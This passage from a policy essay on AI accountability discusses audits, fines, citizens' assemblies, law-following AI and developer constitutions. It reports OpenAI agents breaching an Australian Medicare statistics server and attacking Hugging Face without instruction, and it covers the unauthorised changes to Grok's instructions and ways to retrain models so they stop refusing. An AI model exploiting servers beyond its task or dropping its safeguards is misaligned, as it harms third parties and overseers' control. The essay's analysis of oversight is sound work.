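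The experiment made all these changes together, so it can't show which of them produced the results. Engineers can also repeat a pollution measurement far more easily than an evaluation of a frontier model. Even so, funding auditors through a levy on developers and having a public body assign them would be a cheap reform that directly addresses the weakness the economists found.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would coordinate tests before release and the reporting of incidents. According to Austin, they modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. She objects that self-regulation works for stockbrokers because the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA, and the new body would have no such overseer. It could still help developers agree on tests, but it will not restrain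 the developers that most need it if members can leave whenever a rule becomes burdensome.

### Evaluators who stay

An annual audit gives a company eleven months to prepare. In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would have continuing access and could notice a change in practice when it happened. Such evaluators might have seen and asked about the message board that OpenAI's agents set up in May.

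OpenAI has named four organisations and published the first protocols for their work. Its November announcement is evidence that it has appointed evaluators, but not yet that they have examined anything or that OpenAI has changed a decision because of them. Anthropic's public commitment in September is weaker evidence because it doesn't show who has started work or what they can see. Useful evidence would include names, start dates, a list of the systems the evaluators cannot enter, and an example of a finding that the company would have preferred to keep private.

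An evaluator who works alongside a company's engineers for two years, and hopes to renew the arrangement, may come to see problems as the engineers do. Financial auditors face the same danger, so American rules require audit firms to change the lead partner on an audit every five years.

Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a committee of the Australian parliament wants the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Because the government would place them there, a company could not end their access by declining to renew a contract. The committee made the proposal in response to an OpenAI agent's actions four months earlier.

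### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent with fewer safeguards than the models OpenAI sells was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to reach private data at an Australian government institute, then turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It got the website's server to carry out its instructions and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

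OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of past runs. OpenAI told the Australian government 29 days after that, on 10 September, by emailing an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

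OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. Both sides were slow, but OpenAI's delay was much longer and was deliberate. HeadTopics, which reposts press coverage, adds in *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* that the defence minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived. Görgen writes that days after the email, OpenAI published a list of incidents along with its own protocol for reporting them, but left this case off the list.

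The public questioning took place in Sydney on 6 October. Altman did not attend, and OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon apologised and described new monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model reaches the internet in a way it shouldn't. OpenAI conceded that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age, 2026, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report such incidents. They admitted that they currently decide for themselves whether to report them (ČT24, *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*).

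Bovens's elements were only partly met in Australia. The country got an explanation, but it came late, and OpenAI controlled its timing until September. A parliamentary committee questioned the company in public, but not its chief executive. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, passed judgement when he called the incident "completely unacceptable". No formal consequence has followed. OpenAI was embarrassed and changed its monitoring, which matters, but no Australian body required the change.

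It is not entirely clear why there was no penalty. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, but also that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. If nobody investigated, nobody has tested whether the law already covers an agent like this one. Several Australian experts wanted a prosecution. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law, he did not answer directly.

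The Australian government has promised to close the gap. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that refuse independent checks or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes one proposed crime, failure to prevent, which a company would commit if a model it had developed did harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Legislation is expected to reach parliament in 2027. Little has changed in law so far, because the recommendations ask officials to consider reporting duties but do not create any, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) stresses.

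The American and European laws would probably not have done better. OpenAI's 29 days are nearly twice the 15 that California allows and almost ten times New York's 72 hours, but California's SB 53 applies its deadline only to a "critical safety incident". This generally means death, injury or the materialisation of a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that copied some files from a statistics website probably does not qualify. The EU's definition of a serious incident is also aimed at grave harm, and the agent was an internal one.

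The Accord describes this conduct almost exactly. If it had been in force in June and OpenAI had complied, OpenAI would have reported the breach to a committee of its own directors, and Australians would have learned of it only if those directors chose to tell them. A better rule would set a low threshold for confidential reports to a regulator and to the system's owner, and keep the high threshold for publication. The regulator could then learn from near misses, which do little harm, instead of hearing only about disasters when it is too late to prevent them.

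### What a fine has to outweigh

A penalty deters a company if it expects to lose more by breaking a rule than it gains. Take an illustrative developer with a turnover of $40 billion. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $1.2 billion. If the company puts the chance of enforcement at 25%, the expected cost is

0.25 × $1.2 billion = $0.3 billion.

That chance is the product of several others. If the Commission has an even chance of discovering a violation, and then an even chance of proving it and imposing the full fine, the overall chance is 25%. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the true expected cost is probably lower.

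Suppose the violation is skipping a safety test, which lets the company release its model first and stay ahead for seven weeks, the typical length of a lead. The company's ordinary sales in those weeks are $5.4 billion. If being first raises sales by 10% and half of the increase is profit, the company gains $0.27 billion, and the threat of a fine is just enough to stop it. If being first raises sales by 20%, the company gains $0.54 billion and skips the test.

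For the same fine to deter a company from pursuing that larger gain, the chance of enforcement would have to reach 45%. A gain above $1.2 billion would be worth pursuing even if the fine were certain. If a company believed that the first developer to automate AI research would stay ahead for years, it would put the gain far above $1.2 billion, and a fine of a few per cent couldn't deter it.

The penalties in the state laws are far smaller. SB 53's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which this company takes in every 13 minutes. A court case can still hurt the company through legal costs, bad publicity and what it has to reveal. California's attorney general has also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which shows that a state does not have to rely on one statute.

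Losing a market may matter more than a fine. If Europe provides a quarter of the company's sales, ten weeks without the model there would cost it about $0.96 billion in profit. At a 25% chance of this happening, the expected loss is $0.24 billion. Adding the expected fine brings the total to $0.54 billion, which almost exactly cancels the larger gain. But the threat will only deter the company if it is believable, and European hospitals and firms that depended on the model would press the Commission not to carry it out.

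Australia also plans to give some protection to companies that report promptly. Suppose a timely report cuts the fine from $1.2 billion to $0.12 billion. A company that sees a 25% chance of discovery will report, because staying silent would cost it $0.3 billion on average. At a 5% chance, silence would cost only $0.06 billion, so the company won't report. Leniency therefore works only if outsiders can find violations without the company's help, in this example at least 10% of the time. Outsiders sometimes can, as Görgen notes: researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found that OpenAI's agents had entered websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, something OpenAI itself had missed.

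### Giving the public a direct say

In all these arrangements, officials represent the public. Austin thinks this is failing in the United States, where a few executives and officials settle the rules in private meetings. She cites polls in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation, 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction to let safeguards catch up, and 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". She argues that any legitimate system must at least be representative, transparent and accountable.

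Polls measure support for an idea before people have considered its drawbacks. Someone who favours a pause in AI development may change their mind if it delays a treatment they need. A citizens' assembly is a better way to weigh such trade-offs. Organisers choose perhaps a hundred people by lot, so that they roughly match the population. The members hear evidence from opposing experts and debate it over several weekends before voting on recommendations. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens to consider its ban on abortion, and voters repealed the ban in a 2018 referendum.

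Standards bodies, such as the one the developers are planning, could also reserve seats for members of the public. The Australian committee wants a standing parliamentary inquiry into AI, where ordinary people could regularly submit evidence. Americans already vote directly on data centres, and have rejected nearly all of those put to them. These votes give local people power over where companies build, but not over what they train there.

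Public participation can also take place without binding anyone. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot, and used the results to train an experimental model. Anthropic chose the question and had no duty to follow the answer, so by Bovens's test this was consultation rather than accountability. An assembly would be part of an accountability relation only if somebody had to respond to its recommendations and faced consequences for ignoring them.

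Most people can't interpret a test of a frontier model, but neither can most judges or legislators, who rely on experts for the facts and then decide what to do about them. Altman recently said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. How many bad things to accept, and who should bear them, is a question about values, and running an AI company gives nobody special authority to answer it. An assembly would still need experts to estimate how likely the bad things are, and if it heard only from the developers' experts, it would probably agree with them.

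Speed is a more serious difficulty. The Irish assembly took five months over abortion, and the referendum came 13 months after that. The lead in AI might change hands ten times in that time. An assembly would be too slow to decide whether to release a particular model, but it could decide beforehand which risks should stop any release and leave a regulator to apply those limits. Its members could not foresee everything, and they would have to meet again when the technology changed.

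Some information also has to stay secret, since publishing how an agent broke into a server helps the next attacker. The Australian case suggests that often only a little needs to be secret. The tabled emails showed who knew what and when, without harming anyone's security, because technicians had already dealt with the flaw. The government has withheld the full review, apparently on grounds of national security, so Australians have to take the ministers' word for what it says. A few legislators with security clearance could read such a report and tell their colleagues whether the published summary was fair.

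Jurisdiction is the hardest problem, because most people live in countries with no frontier developer. The Australian committee wants companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. A company could avoid this by training elsewhere. A condition on selling to Australian customers would work better, because it would apply wherever the company trained its models. Australia has also refused OpenAI and Anthropic an exemption from copyright law, so they need licences from Australian rights holders.

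If a small country such as Australia demanded too much, a developer might withdraw. Australians would then lose the product, while its agents could still reach their websites from abroad. A developer would find it harder to withdraw from several countries that acted together. The EU has shown that the government of a large market can set rules for companies based elsewhere, but those rules protect people outside the EU only as a side effect, and Australians have no vote in choosing the Commission.

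## Limits built into AI systems and into access to them

Courts and auditors usually find out about an AI system's actions afterward. Soldiers and officials can stop an unlawful order earlier by refusing to carry it out. If AI replaces them, that safeguard disappears unless designers build the AI to refuse such orders, or using or changing it requires more than one person.

### Loyal within the law

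In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should serve their superiors loyally, but only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that benefits the person it serves. A henchman can seem law-abiding for years, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped.

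In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is losing her campaign for re-election has AI advisers that can pass her orders straight to military units. The system is meant for crises in which she can't reach the defence secretary. She secretly uses one of the advisers to order a team of AI agents that specialise in cyber operations to assassinate her opponent. Human officers would have a duty to disobey and could go to prison if they didn't, but AI agents can't be imprisoned.

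Lawsuits would not fill the gap. Suppose a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, ruining the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will usually pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, O'Keefe and colleagues think he might have nobody to sue. The agent is not a legal person, the staff it deceived meant no harm, and some states are immune from such claims. Even when a victim wins, the damages come from public money, not from the officials responsible, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) points out. The scholars at that workshop disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain private companies that use AI agents, but few disputed that lawsuits would restrain a government's AI agents less than they restrain its human staff.

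In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify that AI agents obey the law before giving them any official power. Governments already screen people this way, for example by generally barring convicted felons from jobs at the FBI. Courts could also annul orders from agents that had not passed this check, and chipmakers could design chips that run only certified agents.

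The proposal assumes that developers can make an agent follow the law reliably, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 although no one had told them to.

### Whose reading of the law

An agent could rely on its own reading of the law. But a model may reach an eccentric conclusion, and if thousands of agencies run copies of that model, they will all act on it at once. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for an agent to predict how a court would rule. The agent would have to ignore its own ability to influence the outcome, such as by bribing the judge or persuading the president to grant a pardon. Predicting rulings also fails for the many rules that bind a government but never come before a court.

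Law-following AI agents could also defer to the president's interpretation of the law. An American president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through lawyers at the Department of Justice. If agents had to accept these, they would carry out any order that the president's lawyers had approved. But if Congress told agents to ignore them, it might intrude on the president's constitutional authority. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether agents should defer to the president, although the answer determines whether law-following AI would restrain a president at all.

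Giving the decision to judges concentrates power in a new place if a single judge can change how every government agent behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges drawn at random from around the country. Suppose one judge in ten would approve an order that the rest would reject. Lawyers who can choose their court will take the case to one of those judges. The chance that at least two judges on a random panel of three would approve the order is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or about 3%.

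When the law is unclear, O'Keefe and colleagues would let an AI agent take some legal risk, since even good lawyers can't always predict how a rule applies. The more harm an action could do, the less legal risk the agent should take. An agent that sees a 20% chance that an order is illegal could reasonably go ahead with a routine purchase, but not with the arrest of an opposition candidate.

When the law is clear but unjust, a law-following agent obeys it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this because they consider the law in a democracy a more legitimate limit than a developer's own values. Law also comes from a short list of recognised sources, and courts can settle disputes about it. But law-following AI protects much better against a sudden coup than against a leader who wins control of the legislature and then changes the laws. The agents would enforce the new laws as faithfully as the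 old ones.

Some conduct is lawful only because legislators did not foresee it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may not cover acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. The mass surveillance that Anthropic refused to support may be one such act. Many laws also depend on what a person intended, and it is unclear how to apply that test to software.

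### What developers have written

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the passage on power, in which Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic writes that Claude should refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if "the request comes from Anthropic itself."

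So on paper, the rule binds the developer. But *Claude's Constitution* also ranks human oversight above Claude's ethics for now, because imperfect training could give Claude the wrong values. Claude may decline an order from Anthropic, but it should not resist legitimate efforts to correct it. If Anthropic's leaders retrained Claude to obey them, Claude could object only by arguing that the retraining was illegitimate.

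Anthropic can also rewrite the document. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi notes that Anthropic doesn't say who is in charge of changes or who must approve them, though he agrees that it is too early to make the text hard to amend. The constitution applies to general-access Claude models, and Anthropic says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. If those include models for armed forces or intelligence agencies, the rule may be weakest in the models where someone trying to take power would gain most from removing it.

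OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) presents a set of "red-line principles" as the company's own commitments. It calls human safety and human rights "paramount to OpenAI's mission" and says OpenAI will not allow its models to be used to erode participation in civic processes. That covers some ways to seize power, but it is less direct than Anthropic's instruction to its AI to refuse Anthropic itself. OpenAI's notes on its August 2026 update mention no change to these principles.

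In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to use system messages to make ChatGPT deliberately less objective. System messages are standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user types anything. The promise restrains OpenAI directly, but it covers only products that OpenAI runs itself. A government that built its own service on an OpenAI model could still write slanted instructions unless another rule stopped it.

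### What happened to Grok

In February 2025, users who asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to reveal its instructions found that it had been told to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

On 14 May somebody changed Grok's instructions again. Grok, which answers questions publicly on Musk's social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. People noticed within hours because the answers made no sense. The next day xAI said that an unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it, whom the company did not name, had bypassed its review process. xAI promised to publish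 Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor the answers around the clock.

In July the company itself changed Grok's instructions. After Musk complained that Grok repeated the mainstream media and promised to fix it, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts, withdrew the instruction and apologised. It mainly blamed a code update that had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts. Days later, users of the new Grok 4 saw it search for Musk's opinions before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians, and xAI changed the instructions again.

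A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's answers, but the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million six days after Grok's posts about Hitler. No outside body established who ordered the changes to Grok in February and May, so the public has only xAI's account.

The reforms after May were useful, because outsiders could read July's new instruction in the text that xAI had begun to publish. But a review process designed to stop an employee who acts alone doesn't stop an owner who wants the change. All these changes were also crude. If xAI had instead trained a mild slant into the model's weights, outsiders would have had no suspicious line to find. The case shows that a few people can change overnight what a chatbot tells a very large audience, but it doesn't show how many people in that audience changed their minds.

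### Five limits and how to remove them

Forethought recommends several limits that don't depend on the AI's own judgement. Each has a different weak point.

| Limit | What it prevents | Who could remove it | How removal would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the model specification | Secret changes to what an AI is meant to do | The developer | A rule vanishes from the text, or the AI stops following it |
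| Independent audits for secret loyalties | An insider planting a hidden allegiance | The developer, unless a law requires the audit | A report is late, missing or narrower than the last |
| Several approvals for sensitive changes | One person altering a model alone | Whoever controls the approval software or picks the approvers | An outside copy of the log lacks a signature |
| Capable models for legislatures and auditors | A company or executive having far better AI than those who check it | The developer, or a government that classifies the model | Access stops, or results on a fixed set of tasks get worse |
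| Several suppliers of government AI | One company's hidden flaw or loyalty reaching every agency | The officials who buy the AI | Contracts go to fewer companies, unless the contracts are secret |

A published specification helps only if the developer uses it. A company could publish one document and train its model on another, so outsiders have to test the model's behaviour against the published one. Forethought wants several independent groups to do this.

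An audit for secret loyalties has to examine the training data and the code as well as the finished model, because a model with a hidden allegiance would behave normally in ordinary tests. A clean result is weaker evidence if the developer's technology is far ahead of the auditors' own, since the auditors may not know what to look for. Access to the best models would help them, which is also a reason for sharing those models with legislatures. A parliamentary committee could use one to search a ministry's records or to check the legal advice behind an emergency decree. The supplier could secretly give the committee a weaker version, so the committee's staff should regularly compare their results with those of other users.

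In the Grok incident in May, somebody bypassed xAI's review process, which shows why approvals need technical enforcement. It would be safer if the software could not load new instructions or weights until several people had approved them with their own keys. Forethought says a developer's security should hold even against its senior executives, which is difficult if the chief executive can dismiss anyone who withholds approval. Someone whose job doesn't depend on the chief executive should therefore hold one of the keys.

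Buying from several suppliers protects less than it seems to if the suppliers all use the same company's AI to write their code, or if a few systems are enough to seize power while the rest do nothing. Forethought adds that no one person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The government can also reduce the number of suppliers, as the Pentagon did when it dropped Anthropic.

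Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these limits. It thinks some would be harder to remove, including government oversight and terms of service that a supplier enforces by technical means. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon lacked such means. A supplier that could shut down a model after delivery could enforce its limits, but a private company could then switch off part of a country's defences. Sharing the shutdown key with a court or legislative officer would prevent the company from doing this alone, but would slow decisions.

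### A disputed election

Suppose a president narrowly loses an election and claims that a foreign power tampered with the count in three states. He orders the government's AI agents to take control of those states' election computers and stop officials from reporting results. One federal court allows the order, another forbids it, and the Supreme Court has not yet ruled.

AI agents that obey the executive act at once. This may save the election if the foreign attack is real, but if the attack is an excuse, the agents end the election despite the courts' disagreement. Human officials might have hesitated, asked their own lawyers or leaked the order.

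If AI agents obey the latest court order, whoever gets the last favorable ruling controls them, so each side will keep looking for another willing judge. It would be better for agents to follow the highest court with authority over the case, but two courts of equal rank in different regions can disagree for weeks. The agents would also need a reliable way to tell a real court order from a forgery.

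Agents that refuse both stay out of the dispute until someone settles it. The scenario *AI 2027*, which O'Keefe and colleagues quote, suggests that military AI could stay out of a constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. That works only while there are enough human soldiers. Standing aside also favours whoever already holds the buildings or has a small force that will act. If the agents also run the payroll and answer emergency calls, a complete refusal could hurt people outside the dispute.

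The choice depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Let q be the chance that the order is unlawful, L the harm from carrying out an unlawful order, and D the harm from refusing a lawful one. Refusing is better if

qL > (1 − q)D, which means q > D/(L + D).

If wrongly overturning an election is 20 times as bad as wrongly delaying the government's response, the agents should refuse an order whenever the chance that it is unlawful is above 1/21, or about 5%. When two courts disagree about an order, that chance is almost certainly higher than 5%. If refusing could let a foreign power steal the election, wrongly delaying the response might be as bad as wrongly overturning the election, and the threshold would rise to 50%.

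This favours a narrow refusal over a complete one. The agents would refuse any task that could decide the result, such as seizing election computers or arresting officials, but would keep paying salaries and answering emergency calls. They would also preserve the evidence and report the order to the courts and the legislature. They could help the states look for signs of tampering, which would reduce the harm from refusing if the president was right.

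Even a narrow refusal takes time, and if the delay causes an election deadline to be missed, it helps whichever side gains from that. But some deadlines also help the agents decide whose orders to follow. An American president's term ends at noon on 20 January. A law-following agent would stop taking his orders then unless Congress had recorded his re-election, even if nobody had agreed on his successor.

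### Who writes the refusals, and who can remove them

Whoever decides which orders the agents refuse also has some control over the election. Lawfare, a legal publication, published an essay about where a company gets the authority to write something it calls a constitution. OpenAI gives a similar reason for not training its models to decide which instructions are good for society, saying it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

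Law-following AI partly addresses this objection, because elected legislators write the laws. Somebody still has to choose which laws the agent follows, whose interpretation of them it accepts and how much legal risk it takes. A developer that made its agents slightly too cautious could slow down a government it disliked and say it was only obeying the law. Legislators could make and publish these choices themselves, leaving developers the technical work of implementing them.

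In the United States, developers may also need a statute to protect them. Under the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate", the Pentagon could perhaps label a law-following model a supply chain risk, as it did with Claude. That label would be much harder to justify if Congress had required government AI to follow the law.

The more serious objection is that a chief executive or head of state who has a model's weights, enough chips and capable engineers can train the model to stop refusing. The rules inside the model can't prevent this, and the people with the most power are the best placed to do it. Limits on access can still make them take longer and involve more people, any of whom might object or tell outsiders. Forethought thinks this added difficulty could matter a great deal, because a leader may consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity appears.

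That protection weakens if AI can do the retraining. Forethought therefore wants the AI systems that do research to refuse to plant secret loyalties or help anyone get around security. A leader would then need human engineers to retrain those systems first, unless he already had an obedient AI that could do it. So the refusals and the shared keys have to be in place before AI takes over AI research. A legislature could start with government systems by giving someone outside the executive one of the keys needed to load a new model. A president could tell the human technicians to bypass this safeguard, but they could refuse.
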